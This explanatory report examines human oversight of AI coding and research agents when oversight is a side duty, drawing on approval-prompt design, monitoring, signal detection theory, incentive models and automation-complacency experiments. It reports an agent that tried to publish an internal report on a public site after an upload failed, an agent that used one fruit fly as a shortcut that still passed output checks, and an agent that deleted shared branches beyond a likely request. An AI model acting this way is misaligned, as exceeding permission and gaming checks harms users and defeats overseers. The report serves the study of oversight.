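# Oversight of AI agents as a side duty: evidence on quality and staffing

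## What it means for oversight of AI agents to be a side duty

Oversight of AI agents means supervising software that acts on someone's behalf, so that people notice its failures and deal with them. Very often the person who does this has another job. For example, a developer who is halfway through adding a feature to a program has handed part of the work to a coding agent. While she is writing something else, the agent stops and asks for permission to run `make clean && make` in the shell, the text interface through which a computer takes commands. This removes the files left over from earlier builds and compiles the program again. She wanted a fresh build, so the command looks right, and she would like to get back to her own code.

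The `make` program looks up its instructions in a file in the project, so the text of `make clean` doesn't show what the command will do. It runs whatever the file lists under "clean". Usually that deletes build files, but if someone has added a folder of test data to the list, it deletes the test data as well. To judge the command properly, the developer would have to open the file. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' commands, uses the same example and points out that a file edit specifies its changes in the request, whereas a shell command can invoke code that its text does not show.

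Besides judging whether a command is dangerous, a developer must judge whether it fits the task she delegated, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes a command that may not have fit the task in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a well-formed command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

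### What there is to oversee

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools, whereas older software follows a fixed script. The agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it finishes or has to ask a person something. Its tools may include a shell, a mailbox or a company's expense system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) does not count programs that only auto-complete code as agents. An overseer can reject a suggested completion before it takes effect, but an agent may have changed a dozen files before she looks.

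She can check such a system at several points. The smallest thing she can check is a single action, through a permission prompt, which is a request to approve the action before it runs. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. She can instead read, edit and approve a plan before any of its steps are carried out. Or she can inspect the finished work.

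The remaining option is for an automated monitor, a model or classifier, to check the agent's actions first and for a person to handle what it flags. Some monitors check actions before they run. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that its classifier judges dangerous, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and team plans in August, so many developers already see fewer prompts. Other monitors check actions afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies have monitor models read transcripts of their internal agents' actions and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge each flagged case and choose a response. Sorting alerts into those to dismiss,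 investigate or escalate is called alert triage.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these positions, although a person in each one sees different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one low-level command. The same survey adds that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has had no control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, based on how risky and how reversible the action is.

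### Why checking the finished work can miss harm

Inspecting the result is the most familiar kind of checking, but it misses much of what an agent does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report a case from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. The agent was supposed to average the speeds of all the fruit flies in a group and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at nearly the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the laboratory's tolerance and the agent would have passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the record of how the agent had reached its answer.

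In that case, the answer was right but the method was wrong. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which deals with detecting failures in agents' activity records, makes the same distinction for customer-service tasks, because checking that a database ends up in the correct state does not establish that the agent followed the required procedure.

An agent can also do harm that doesn't show in its finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, stress that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, a reviewer could not have told from the report that it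 had been published.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing agents' output does not reliably detect their errors. Testing before deployment cannot fill this gap, because agents are meant to find their own way through unscripted situations, so nobody can list their possible sequences of actions in advance. Thorough tests of multi-step behaviour also cost more than most deployers can afford. They conclude that agents have to be assessed in real time and that human supervision has to reach further into the process.

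The premises are convincing, but they support a somewhat narrower conclusion than the one Mitchell and colleagues draw. The fruit-fly shortcut was found in the record after the run, which was early enough because the task was only a test. A check during the run is indispensable when nobody can undo the harm, as with a published secret or a deleted database. The premises also don't show that a person must do the checking. Mitchell and colleagues do want automated checks, but as a supplement, for properties that require no judgement. Auto mode already goes beyond that, since its classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action. Yet Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems on which customers depend, so people still have to do some of the checking where a mistake would do the most harm.

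### Three arrangements and the dedicated reviewer

Oversight of AI agents is a side duty when the person responsible for it is paid chiefly for other work, her main task, and is usually judged on that work too. The agents that companies now sell tend to create this situation by default. The user pursues her own goal with the agent and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, is also expected to authorise its actions and foresee their consequences. Side-duty arrangements differ considerably, however, in what the person has to do.

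In one form of side-duty oversight, a worker does her main task in one window and occasionally checks an agent running in another. Wu and colleagues list monitoring agents while doing other tasks as a supervision activity. The worker has no signal for when to look, so a harmful step may start and finish between checks.

In another, she interrupts her main task to check on the agent when she gets a prompt or an alert, as in the case of the developer and her build command. She doesn't have to guess when to look, but she has to drop her train of thought, work out what the agent is doing and why, decide, and then find her place again. An engineer who gets a phone alert about a colleague's agent has to do the same, and it is harder for her because she has never seen the task before.

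A person with another job may also take a turn at oversight in protected time, meaning hours when she does nothing else. For example, an engineer might read flagged transcripts every Tuesday afternoon and write code for the rest of the week. During that afternoon she may work just as a full-time reviewer does, but her manager appraises her on the code, and she has a deadline on Wednesday. She also sees only a tenth of the cases that a full-time colleague sees, so she learns more slowly to recognize a bad one. However, she may arrive fresher.

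A dedicated reviewer has no task while on duty other than checking the system or its alerts. This doesn't guarantee good oversight, because she can still be bored, badly trained, or answerable to the manager whose agents she is checking. She can also be less able than the developer to make some judgements, because she lacks context. A developer who typed "clean up old branches" knows which branches he meant, while a reviewer in another department has to infer it from the transcript. Anyone arguing for dedicated reviewers has to show that their other advantages outweigh this loss of context.

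### What changes when oversight joins another job

Four things can change: attention, available time, incentives, and independence from the work under review.

Attention means that the overseer is thinking about the agent when it takes a harmful step. Available time is separate, because even an overseer with nothing else on her mind needs minutes to find out what happened. Passi and Singh describe a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, and few people with a deadline for their own work will spend that long.

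Incentives concern what the overseer gains or loses by checking. Refusing a command lowers her own output the same day, while the harm from approving a bad one may come late, fall on another team, or never occur. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. Organisations can also encourage checking by holding the user responsible for whatever the agent does, but this gives her no extra time to read the log. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position absorb the blame for failures they lacked the authority or resources to prevent.

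Independence means that the overseer has no stake in the particular piece of work she is checking. The developer wants her build to succeed, and she wrote the instruction that the agent may have misread, so objecting partly means finding fault with herself. Mitchell and colleagues propose role separation, in which the person who oversees does not benefit from approval. Independence is different from incentives. An engineer who reviews another team's agents on Tuesday afternoons has no stake in their work, but her bonus still depends on her own code. A full-time reviewer on the payroll of the team she checks may earn her bonus for careful reviewing and still find it awkward to stop that team's launch.

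Protected time restores people's attention and hours for oversight but doesn't change their incentives. It makes their oversight more independent only if they review agents other than their own.

Studies relevant to side duties often vary several of these at once. Developers who answer prompts between edits differ from full-time reviewers in all four, and probably in training and temperament as well. If the full-time reviewers catch more problems, an employer has some reason to hire them, but can't tell from the comparison whether giving developers a free afternoon for review or changing their bonus scheme would have done as much for less money. An experiment that only gives half its participants a second task isolates the effect of divided attention much better, but it provides little evidence about someone who is checking her own project with her appraisal at stake.

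### Catch rates, false alarms and lapses

The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty events that the overseer both detects and either stops or reports. Engineers who build automated monitors often report the false-negative rate instead. In Anthropic's post on auto mode, this is the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, so a catch rate of 80% is a false-negative rate of 20%. A false alarm is an alert or objection about something harmless.

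Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a working day, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer judges every one. She stops six of the ten harmful actions, a catch rate of 60%, and also objects to 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Since 20 of her 26 objections are false alarms, her colleagues will find her wrong about three times in four when she objects, even though she objects to only 2% of harmless actions.

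She has approved 974 actions, or 97.4%. A reviewer who refused 26 harmless actions at random and approved all ten harmful ones would have the same approval rate but a catch rate of zero. An approval rate alone, such as the 97% that Anthropic gives for permission prompts in Claude Code, cannot distinguish the two reviewers.

A catch rate also doesn't measure when harmful actions were caught. Someone who reviews transcripts of completed actions could report every harmful one without preventing any, which is a good reason for companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection, as GovAI recommends.

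The vigilance decrement is the fall in catch rate over a period of watching. If the reviewer stopped four of the five harmful actions in the morning but only two of the five in the afternoon, her catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, which the day's average of 60% doesn't show. With so few events, the drop could be chance. Real harmful actions are even rarer, so measuring a catch rate usually requires planting some. AI companies already test their monitors this way, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to test the people who review it. How well the results reflect real performance depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

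Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the frequency and severity of its failures warrant, so that some get past. A reviewer who opens one file in twenty may be sensible if faults are rare and easy to undo, but complacent if one of them could wipe a production database. Passi and Singh observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because long runs of correct work make people complacent. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, develops over hours on watch and can affect someone watching a plain radar screen with no automation. Complacency grows out of trust in the machine, so an overseer may already be complacent when her shift starts.

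## Theories of divided attention, task switching and incentives

Suppose a developer approves an AI agent's command, and it deletes the test data. The log records her approval but not her reason for it. She may have read the command while still thinking about the function she was writing, dismissed a doubt because similar commands had always been fine, or decided that opening the file wasn't worth her time. Psychologists and economists have separate theories of these failures, and the remedies differ.

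### Why reading an agent's actions competes with writing code

People can follow a conversation while driving far better than they can read a letter, even if the letter is no harder to understand. Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) sets out multiple-resource theory, in which people have several limited supplies of mental resources, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. A theory in which all tasks draw on one pool of mental effort has trouble explaining the driving example. In multiple-resource theory, perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. Verbal work also uses different resources from spatial work, and hearing uses different resources from seeing. Within vision, the focal vision used for reading draws on different resources from the ambient vision that keeps people upright or in lane.

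Writing code and reading an agent's commands make the same demands on all four kinds of resource in Wickens's model. A simple version of the model gives each pair of tasks a score. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and each kind of resource they share adds a point. Difficult coding and a difficult command therefore score 8, the maximum. If a synthetic voice read the command aloud, the two visual conflicts would disappear and the score would drop to 6, but the developer would still be handling two pieces of language at once.

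Wickens and William Horrey tested a version of the model on drivers who did a second task in a simulator, on roads of varying difficulty. It explained 98% of the variation between conditions in how much the drivers' responses to hazards suffered, but it failed to predict how well they kept in lane, partly because they treated lane keeping as their primary task and protected it. This failure matters more for oversight than the model's successes, because the score predicts how much two tasks will interfere but not which of them will suffer. A developer who protects her code the way the drivers protected lane keeping will let the checking suffer.

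The theory also explains little about people with spare capacity. A developer waiting for her tests to finish can read a command as well as anyone. A busy developer can't read code and a command at once, so she alternates between them, and the theory applies to her mainly when she keeps the code in mind while reading the command.

This explanation would be weaker if a demanding main task left the catch rate unchanged, because dividing attention would then not be the problem. Experiments in which people monitor automation alongside other tasks test this directly. The explanation would also be weaker if an equally difficult spatial task with no reading lowered the catch rate as much as coding, because a single pool of effort would then explain the loss just as well.

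### Why rare faults favour approval

An overseer can also notice that an action looks odd and still approve it, because it doesn't look odd enough to stop for. Signal detection theory separates this from a failure to see any difference. It assumes that every action gives her some impression of danger, that harmful actions give a stronger impression on average, and that the two ranges overlap. She objects when the impression passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and her response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

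d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the reviewer's catch rate and F is the share of harmless actions she objects to. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means she needs more evidence before she objects. A reviewer who stops 60% of harmful actions and objects to 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3 and a c of 0.9.

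The best place for the threshold depends on p, the share of actions that are harmful, and on what mistakes cost. She should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

This corresponds to a criterion of c = ln β / d′. Suppose the reviewer considers approving a harmful action and rejecting a harmless one equally bad, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If one action in 100 is harmful, her best threshold catches 20% of harmful actions. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it catches 0.2%. She approves practically everything, although she is as good as before at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

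A miss usually costs much more than a false alarm. If a miss costs $50,000 and a needless objection costs $5, the difference in cost offsets the rarity of harmful actions, and β is 1. The best threshold then catches 88% of harmful actions, but it also means objecting to one harmless action in eight, which few developers would tolerate.

People often respond to rarity as the theory predicts, but not always. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people searched simulated baggage X-rays for weapons. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose considerably, mainly because the searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one. In the paper's own experiment, 51 people judged whether coloured dots were blue, and partway through, the share of dots from the blue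 half of the range dropped from 50% to 10%. When they were told after each answer whether they were right, they became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue. Without that feedback, they became more willing. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who see their errors notice that most of them are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. People who see only their own answers may instead notice that they seldom say "blue" any more, and start saying it more often to compensate.

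A developer who refuses a harmless command soon finds out, because her build doesn't run, but she may never learn that she approved a harmful one. This should push her towards approving, perhaps more strongly than in the experiment, where people also heard about their misses. An analyst who reads transcripts and never learns what became of her reports might instead come to report more. Both predictions go beyond the data, since nobody in the experiment got one-sided feedback, and blue dots at 10% were a thousand times as common as harmful actions at a rate of one in 10,000.

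*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory is just as useful for comparing developers with dedicated reviewers. If developers catch fewer harmful actions but object to as many harmless ones, they have lower sensitivity, as divided attention would predict. If they object less often to both, they have a stricter criterion for objecting, and the more likely cause is incentives or the rarity of harmful actions.

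Unread requests can spoil this test. If the reviewer with a d′ of 2.3 reads only half the requests and approves the rest unseen, her catch rate falls to 30% and her objections to harmless actions fall to 1%, which gives a d′ of 1.8. She judges the requests she reads as well as before, but the lower d′ makes her judgment look worse. Researchers therefore have to record which requests people opened.

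### How often it pays to look

Leaving some requests unread may be the right policy. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that there is a best rate at which to check each of several things being watched, and that this rate can be low for a system that seldom fails. Even an operator who checks at the best rate will miss some of what happens between looks. To show that she was complacent, an investigator has to show that she checked less often than that, not just that she missed something. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor system design.

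In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an agent in the background that goes wrong once in 6,000 minutes (100 hours) on average. Each fault does $10 of damage a minute until she checks the agent, and each check costs $2 of her working time. If she checks every T minutes, the checks cost 2/T dollars a minute, and the damage averages 10 × (T/2) / 6,000 dollars a minute. The total is lowest when T is √2,400, or about 49 minutes. Even on this schedule, the average fault runs for nearly 25 minutes and does about $245 of damage. If faults were a hundred times rarer, the best interval would be ten times longer, or about eight hours.

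Whether people should monitor more reliable automation differently depends on how the costs work. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* analyses a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In its model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with highly reliable automation monitored it at a higher cost than necessary, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

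Moray and Inagaki's argument protects overseers from unfair blame, but it is a weaker defence of not checking AI agents. To choose the best rate of checking, the developer has to know how often the agent fails. The agent's maker may replace the underlying model next month, and a developer who seldom checks is unlikely to notice the difference. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site with trains still running and assumed they could do it again after lunch because nothing had happened, although one uneventful walk was very little evidence that the next would be safe.

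If developers sample optimally, they should check on an agent more often once it gets access to a production database. If their habits stay the same, optimal sampling doesn't explain their behaviour. Some evidence suggests that people ration effort according to what they expect from an AI system. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement, so their reduced effort is poor evidence of blind trust.

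### What it costs to leave a task and come back

The $2 for a look has to cover both the time the developer spends reading and the time she needs to get back into her own code. Psychologists call the delay before her first step on the old task the resumption lag. A cue, such as a half-written comment about the next step, can shorten it.

Suppose a developer gets 20 prompts a day from an AI agent, reads each for half a minute and then needs a minute to get back into her code. She spends 30 minutes a day on prompts, 20 of them getting back into her code. Answering the prompts in four batches of five would cut the total to 14 minutes, but the agent would be idle between batches.

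Switching tasks also affects how well a programmer checks an AI agent's approval prompts. The faster she approves a prompt, the more she remembers of the function she was writing, so she should spend less time reading a prompt that arrives mid-thought than one that arrives when she has just finished something. If researchers varied the timing of prompts and found that programmers caught the same share of problems at both moments, that would be evidence against this explanation.

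A supervisor who puts off a check has to remember to do it later, which psychologists call prospective memory. A permission prompt reminds her because the agent waits for her answer, but nothing stops if she forgets to review last night's transcripts. Forgotten checks should therefore be most common where the agent carries on without her, and a queue with due dates should prevent most of them. If she still skips checks when the queue reminds her, the cause is something other than forgetting.

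Theories of optimal sampling assume that people direct their attention where it is worth most. Wickens lists exceptions, such as interruptions that draw people away against their will and "cognitive tunnelling", which keeps them fixed on one thing when they should look elsewhere. A trivial prompt may break the developer's concentration, or she may be so absorbed in a bug that she ignores an important prompt.

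### Why effort moves to the work that counts

These theories assume that the developer wants to find harmful actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when a worker has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them. (The "agent" of the title is the worker, and the "principal" is the employer.) In one of their examples, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

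Applied to the developer, the model has her divide her effort between code, t₁, and oversight, t₂. The personal cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an extra hour of either is equally tiring. Her employer pays a fixed salary plus α₁ for each unit of measured coding and α₂ for each unit of measured oversight. She adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more equals what it costs her. If she does both tasks, it follows that

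α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

where C′ is the cost of a little more effort. If the employer can't measure oversight, α₂ is zero. Any positive reward for code then breaks the equality, and she puts all her effort into code.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured task. This result depends on their assumption that people willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks. Most developers already have a salary, but if promotion depends on the features they deliver, it acts as a bonus for writing code. Embassy officers who have an oversight role on top of another job also have to prioritize between the two.

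The theory predicts that developers will check less when the rewards for delivering code go up. If they don't, it may be because they take pride in careful work, or because checking and delivering code support each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when effort on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can also help the unmeasured one. A developer who has to build on the agent's code has a reason to read it closely, but that gives her no reason to check whether the agent uploaded a report to a public site.

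### A check that is worth $3 or 15 cents

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes a loss of $50,000, so the expected loss per action is $5. A check that catches 60% of harmful actions saves $3 on average and costs $2, for two minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour. The developer bears 5% of any loss, through blame or a worse appraisal, but the two minutes come entirely out of the work her manager judges her on.

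| Per action | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a check | $5.00 | $0.25 |
| Loss that a check prevents | $3.00 | $0.15 |
| Cost of the check | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Net value of checking | +$1.00 | −$1.85 |

The employer wants the worker to check every action, but she does better by checking none. If divided attention lowers her catch rate below 40%, a check is worth less than $2 even to the employer.

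Forcing the developer to read every request wouldn't remove the conflict, because she also decides how much evidence she needs before she objects. With a d′ of 2.3 and a cost of $5 per false alarm, she would catch 88% of harmful actions at the threshold that is best for her employer. A miss costs her only $2,500, so at the threshold that is best for her, she would catch 44%.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing what the worker loses by neglecting other work. If a manager lowers a developer's output target to fully account for the time she spends checking, she loses nothing by checking, so even a gain of 15 cents is enough reason to do it.

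Rewarding the checks is harder. A bonus for correct decisions is useless, because someone who approves everything is right 9,999 times in 10,000. A bonus for each harmful action she catches would have to be about $33,000 to cover her $2 a check. At 20 requests a day, she would meet one such action every 500 working days. If the agent became ten times as reliable, the bonus would have to be ten times as large. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* reports that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it can cost to motivate people to oversee it.

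The paradox has limits, because if the agent were ten times as reliable, the check would save the employer only 30 cents and would not be worth $2 unless the possible loss had grown too. Planted faults also help. If one request in 100 is a harmless imitation of a harmful action, a bonus of about $333 per catch covers the cost of checking, and the developer can expect to earn that bonus every week or two.

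The employer can also give the checking to someone else. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best division gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong performance pay, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker performance pay and a lighter load. This argument for dedicated reviewers doesn't depend on attention or skill.

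They warn that their model overstates how freely an employer can separate tasks. This is a serious problem here because a reviewer doesn't know what the developer asked for as well as she does. The model also implies that two people should never be jointly responsible for the same task, because the employer would have to pay both for bearing the risk. But it treats their efforts as interchangeable, so adding a second person is no better than having the first spend more time. If a developer and a reviewer each catch 60% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%.

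## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation alongside other tasks

In the early 1990s, psychologists began testing how well people monitor automation as a side duty, using a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. The participant keeps a target centred with a joystick and keeps two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off. She is also responsible for four engine gauges, which a computer normally handles. This is similar to a developer writing code while an agent works in another window, because she has to step in only when the automation fails.

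### Missed faults in the flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked whether people miss more failures when the automation's reliability never changes. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first of their two experiments in detail. In that experiment, 24 adults each did four 30-minute sessions. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge pointer drifted from the centre of its scale. Usually the computer detected the drift, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

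For one group, the computer's reliability was constant. It detected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these participants, and nine of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels each block. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

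In the first block, the two groups did about equally well. In every later block, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the computer had missed. After the fourth block, its catch rate was above 80%, while that of the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but didn't reach the other group's level.

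Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. They also responded equally fast and were equally good at steering and managing fuel, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. The researchers concluded that people who use automation with constant reliability form an early view of how good it is and stop revising that view.

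When the computer's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to the share of missed faults that people caught, even though people whose computer missed seven faults every ten minutes had far more chances to learn that it was unreliable than people whose computer missed two. But there were so few people at each level that the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Low catch rates alone also don't prove complacency, if complacency means checking the computer less often than is optimal.

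In the second experiment, the paper's other 16 participants had only the gauges to monitor. They detected nearly every fault, whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. The faults were therefore easy to see for anyone who was looking, so the steering and fuel tasks must have contributed to the low detection rate in the first experiment. This is good evidence that a second task can severely impair monitoring, although the comparison is between two experiments with different people. It is weaker evidence about someone who watches a reliable system all day, because these participants had a fault to deal with every few minutes.

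### One failure in half an hour

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made failures much rarer in a 1996 experiment with 36 students, in which the automation failed once per 30-minute session. One group did all three simulator tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third watched a much simpler display with nothing else to do.

| What participants did | Failures caught | Early failures compared with late ones |
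|---|---|---|
| Watched the engine gauges only | 88% | Caught equally often |
| Watched the gauges, steered and managed fuel | 58% | Caught more often |
| Watched a simple display only | 42% | Caught more often |

The drop from 88% to 58% fits the earlier result that a second task harms monitoring. But the people with the simple display, who also had no second task, caught the fewest failures of all. An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer relieved of other work will catch more than a busy colleague, and she may catch less if the remaining work is dull enough.

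The right-hand column of the table is evidence for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as people keep watching. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double steps, which they missed more often after the first half hour. Molloy and Parasuraman found a decline within 30 minutes, both in people who were busy with other tasks and in people with almost nothing to do, but not in people who watched only the gauges.

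The order of the three percentages is less certain than these patterns. With about a dozen students in each group, the gap between 58% and 42% is two people. The study's main conclusions rest on other comparisons. One is between early and late failures. The other is within the busy group, which detected engine faults under manual control better than it detected the automation failure. The failure on the simple display also looked different from the one on the gauges, so boredom may not be the only reason people missed it.

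### Display position, experience and priorities

In the first simulator experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks in the middle, so participants might have missed faults because they were looking elsewhere. Singh (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by moving the gauges to the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks. The six whose automation had a constant reliability of 87.5% still monitored it badly, while the six with variable reliability did not. *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* also found no confirmed benefit for eleven qualified pilots when the display for an automated task was moved next to a related one. The samples are tiny, but the results give a developer little reason to expect that she will catch more of an agent's errors just because its log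 is beside her code.

Most equipment in a real cockpit is much more reliable than automation that misses one fault in eight. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays. The studies included a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and caught fewer failures, and their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with it. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were poorer monitors overall.

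Bailey and Scerbo also found that people did worse when the monitoring was more mentally demanding. The students in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, by contrast, did best with the complex display. The two results are compatible if a complex display keeps someone who is only monitoring alert but overloads someone who is also flying the aircraft. If so, an AI agent's detailed transcript would suit a dedicated reviewer better than a developer with a deadline, though these studies did not test that directly.

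In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Changing how the work is divided has shown more promise. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people monitored automation better when tasks moved between the person and the computer during the session. A developer could try something similar by occasionally doing by hand a job she usually gives to her agent.

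Employers also tell side-duty overseers which task comes first. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails* (2025), varied this instruction in a similar simulator with 48 participants, who all worked under both priorities. All tasks were equally important in "good weather", but in a "storm" steering came first and participants scored higher if they switched less between tasks. In the storm, they steered better but caught 13% fewer gauge events (an average of 4.66, compared with 5.37) and answered fewer radio calls. This shows that an instruction and a scoring rule can shift people's attention away from monitoring even when the monitoring task stays the same. The computer sometimes took over the steering but never the gauges, so the experiment did not test complacency.

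### Why searchers miss rare targets

Monitoring experiments don't show what happens when a person looks at every item but almost all of them are harmless. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied this in 2005 with a search task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the prevalence effect.

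In some of these misses, people may have seen the target but pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of tools when half the images had one and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent", because that was nearly always the right answer. Two years later, however, Michael Van Wert and colleagues reported that people searching simulated baggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct their answers.

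Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The shift wasn't reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for beginners. It was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, so the many laboratory studies that give such feedback may exaggerate the effect for jobs without it. The true average may also be smaller because the largest studies found the smallest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

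*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is one of the exceptions. Its participants, including beginners, did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare. The paper suggests this was because the task was fairly easy, since people made few errors overall.

Another possible cause is that people stop thinking about the task. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. But the researchers couldn't assign mind wandering at random, and people may not report it accurately.

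This explanation is partly consistent with the meta-analysis. When the reviewer in the earlier example approves half her requests unread, her measured criterion rises from 0.9 to 1.4, so her lapses look like reluctance to object. But her measured sensitivity also falls, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in sensitivity. Lapses therefore probably explain only part of the effect.

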